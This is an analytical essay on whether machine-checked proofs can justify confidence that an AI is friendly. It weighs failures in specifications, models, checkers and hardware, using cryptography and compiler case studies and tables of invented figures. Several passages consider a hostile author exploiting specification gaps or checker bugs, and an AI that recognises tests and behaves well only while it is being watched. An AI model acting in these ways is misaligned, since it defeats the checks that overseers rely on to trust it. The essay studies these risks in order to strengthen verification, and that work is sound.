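Different inputs can make the checker matter much more. The figures in this table are also invented.

| Case | Specification | Model | Checker | Hardware | All four hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness, honest author | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.56 |
| Friendliness, hostile author | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.28 |
| Narrow property, honest author | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.997 |
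| Narrow property, hostile author | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.50 |

People can state a narrow property, such as that a program never overwrites a certain file, almost perfectly. So even when the proof's author is honest, possible errors in the checker account for about a third of the small remaining doubt, and they account for nearly all of it when the author is hostile.

The figure of 0.5 is for a checker that a capable adversary has had time to study. It may be too low or too high, but 0.999 would be hard to defend after people found eight soundness bugs in Lean within a month. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed another bug, which made Lean appear to accept a tiny proof of the theorem. Philipp, whose verification system does not rely on its AI agents or solvers being correct, found soundness defects in three other proof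 checkers and five solvers.

A hostile author also reduces *s*, because it would look for gaps in the specification and exploit them. If *s* is 50% for the honest author and zero for the hostile one, the honest author's proof justifies 78% confidence and the hostile author's justifies 28%. The author's intentions matter only if a link fails, and here there is a large chance that one does.

### Which links have failed in practice?

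In the first row of the table, the specification and the model are the parts most likely to be wrong. Engineers and cryptographers have relied on proofs for decades, so their record is a partial test of this ranking.

An early security proof failed to cover everything an attacker could do. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that decrypting messages in his encryption system without the key is as hard as factoring a large number. MIRI recounts that Ron Rivest soon found that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice.

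Rabin's system encrypts a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by *n*. If *n* is 77, an attacker can square 10, which gives 100 and leaves the remainder 23, and ask the user to decrypt 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder, and the user may answer 45. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the attacker has factored *n*. Rabin's theorem was true, but its model of the attacker left out requests for decryption.

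Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues presented two digital signature schemes with security proofs in *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing* (2007). Hwang, Lee and Yung broke the second scheme in *Universal Forgery of the Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signature Scheme* (2009) by showing that anyone could forge signatures on any message. MIRI traces the failure to an undetected error in a four-page proof, though it mistakenly identifies the broken scheme as the first one, known as OMS. People had written and checked the proof by hand, and this is the kind of failure that a computer checker is best at preventing.

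CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, has a machine-checked proof. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, which writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for differences in the output. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs.

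Tests with Csmith found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof didn't cover. One made the compiled program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert could therefore generate an impossible instruction, which the next program in the chain rejected. The tests found no bugs in the part that the proof covered after about six years of processor time, though every other compiler tested had bugs there. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran two million more programs through newer versions of CompCert and found no mistranslations.

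*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three formally verified systems meant to keep data consistent across several servers. Eleven were in the layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. One server, for instance, was written as if every request would arrive in one piece, and crashed when one didn't.

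Two bugs were in specifications. Clients sometimes resend a request when they get no reply, so a server has to recognise duplicates. One system recognised them, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the proof still went through. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover duplicates.

The other three bugs were in the verification tools. One tool read the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, and ignored a second message saying that the prover had crashed. This bug, which was not in the prover's logic, meant the tool could report any program as verified, even one containing a false assertion.

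The proofs covered the protocols that keep the servers consistent, and after more than eight months the team had found no errors in those protocols. Users of four comparable systems without proofs had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year.

Newer cases show a similar pattern. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in two partly verified cryptographic libraries, one of which caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in specifications and proofs. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), written for the libraries' developer in February, before that list was final, said that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, disputed this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). Part of the disagreement is about where the verified code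 ends, but a user who relies on the proof also needs the specification to be right. Bhargavan also reports that the developers of an older library, HACL*, had to correct its specifications twice in nine years. Errors in the unverified code around it were more common.

AI-written proofs have failed in the same places. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software written by AI agents. A prover confirmed all 49,280 required statements, but the agents had swapped two inputs when calculating the keys for a secure connection. No statement covered the order of those inputs, and the mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with an independently written one.

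Fonseca's and Kobeissi's lists together contain 29 flaws. Twenty were in unverified code, where the proof wrongly assumed that something worked. Six were in specifications or proofs, and three were in the tools around a prover. This fits the ranking for honest authors. It provides much less evidence about hostile ones, because Fonseca and colleagues didn't study the core of the verifier and nobody had written these proofs to make it accept a false claim. The proofs also covered properties far easier to specify than friendliness.

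### Does friendliness resemble security or sorting?

In an online discussion in 2011, one participant feared that people would prove an AI design safe and then discover that the proof, or its definition of safety, was wrong. Security proofs in cryptography still often failed in this way after decades of work. Another participant replied that proofs of an algorithm's correctness seem to fail less often.

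The first participant suggested two reasons for the difference. Testing quickly exposes a faulty sorting program, so people rarely waste time trying to prove it correct. Correct sorting is also easier to define than security. Friendliness seemed to the first participant even worse than security in both respects, and the second agreed.

The later evidence supports the distinction. CompCert's theorem concerns the relation between a program and its translation, and millions of tests have found no errors in the part of the compiler it covers. Rabin's theorem had to cover everything an attacker might do. A proof of friendliness would be closer to Rabin's, because it would have to cover everything an AI might do to people. But the comparison exaggerates the danger of an invalid step, since many security proofs were written by hand and a machine-checked proof of friendliness would be much less likely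 to contain one.

Chlipala (2018), in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, is more optimistic about incomplete specifications. Many attacks let an intruder take over a program by writing past the end of a block of memory. Such an intruder could make the program violate almost any theorem about it, so proving even a modest theorem rules out the attack. Such proofs help protect an AI from intruders, but an AI can satisfy many modest theorems and still harm people through its ordinary actions.

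Chlipala also argues that a proof covering the whole system exposes mistakes in the system's internal specifications. If someone misdescribes the processor's instructions, the proof that the software and processor work together should fail. Such a proof could catch mistakes like CompCert's PowerPC error, but it would not catch an error in the outermost specification, which for a friendly AI is the definition of what is good for people.

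### Can a proof make people less safe?

Muehlhauser thought that a proof was necessary but not sufficient, and that, all else being equal, it would give people more confidence than they could otherwise have. If a proof were necessary, an AI without a sound one would be certain to fail and *s* in the formula would be zero, and nothing in the record of proved systems supports that. He was right that a proof would add confidence if all else were equal, but other things may change once people have one.

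Suppose people would release an AI only if they had a proof that it was friendly. In the first worked example, the proof raises their confidence that the AI is safe, but releasing it exposes them to a 22% risk they would have avoided by keeping it switched off. If they were going to release the AI anyway on weaker evidence, replacing that evidence with a proof would reduce the danger.

Kobeissi uses the term "verification theatre" for the gap between what people claim to have verified and what they have. Pressure to release a product can widen this gap. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) describes an organisation whose program fails its proof. The organisation can fix the program or weaken the specification until the proof passes. Weakening the specification is hard to notice because it looks like ordinary engineering judgement. The article recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully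 as changes to the program. For an AI, reviewers would also need earlier versions of the specification, since the final proof contains no trace of removed requirements.

Writing a specification can also reduce false confidence, even if the proof is never finished. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes an effort that found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities in the library but did find missing warnings and incorrect explanations of what makes certain functions safe to use. The engineers had to state those conditions exactly before they could prove anything.

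### What other evidence should count?

A failed attempt to find a gap in the specification can raise confidence far more than a better checker. Suppose the specification is right with probability 0.7, and a team of critics would find a gap, if there is one, with probability 0.8. If they find nothing, the probability that the specification is right becomes

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

The chance that all four links hold then rises from 0.56 to 0.74. But if the critics had only a 10% chance of finding a gap, their failure would raise it to just 0.58. These numbers are invented too, but they show why the quality of the search matters. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) makes the related point that whether testing software with random inputs finds bugs depends as much on how reliable the software already is as on the quality of the tests.

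Fonseca and colleagues suggest testing a specification by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether it still passes. Their tool did this automatically by disabling parts of the code, and it rediscovered the missing requirement about duplicate requests. The builders of an AI could alter its design so that it does something everyone considers harmful. If the altered design still satisfies the specification, the specification has a gap. The method takes little effort and can be used before anyone runs the AI, but it can only reveal gaps involving harms that somebody thinks to build in.

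Tests of the finished AI can also expose a faulty model, as the failed connection exposed the swapped inputs. But if the AI can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, a hostile AI would pass just as a friendly one would, so a pass should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely the AI is to be friendly.

A second proof helps most when it has its own specification and model. If we ignore the checker and the hardware, the chance that at least one of two independent proofs is sound is 1 − 0.44² ≈ 0.81. If they share a specification, the chance is only 0.7 × (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.67. The safety case for the later collider also relied on separate arguments. Physicists expected any black holes to evaporate, but they also argued that if black holes could quickly consume the Earth, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

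Real independence is hard to achieve. Philipp's system for checking solvers has two checkers written by different AI agents, but one copies its definitions line by line from the other, so a wrong definition would affect both. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, but they mention an earlier experiment in which separately written programs shared a substantial number of errors. Separately written specifications of friendliness could easily share errors too.

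The longer something has withstood attack, the more confidence it should earn, in proportion to how capable the attackers were. Lean had a good record until people used the AI models of 2026 to attack its kernel. A specification that has to hold against a superintelligence would need critics about as capable as the AI itself, and people would have to trust those critics to report what they found.
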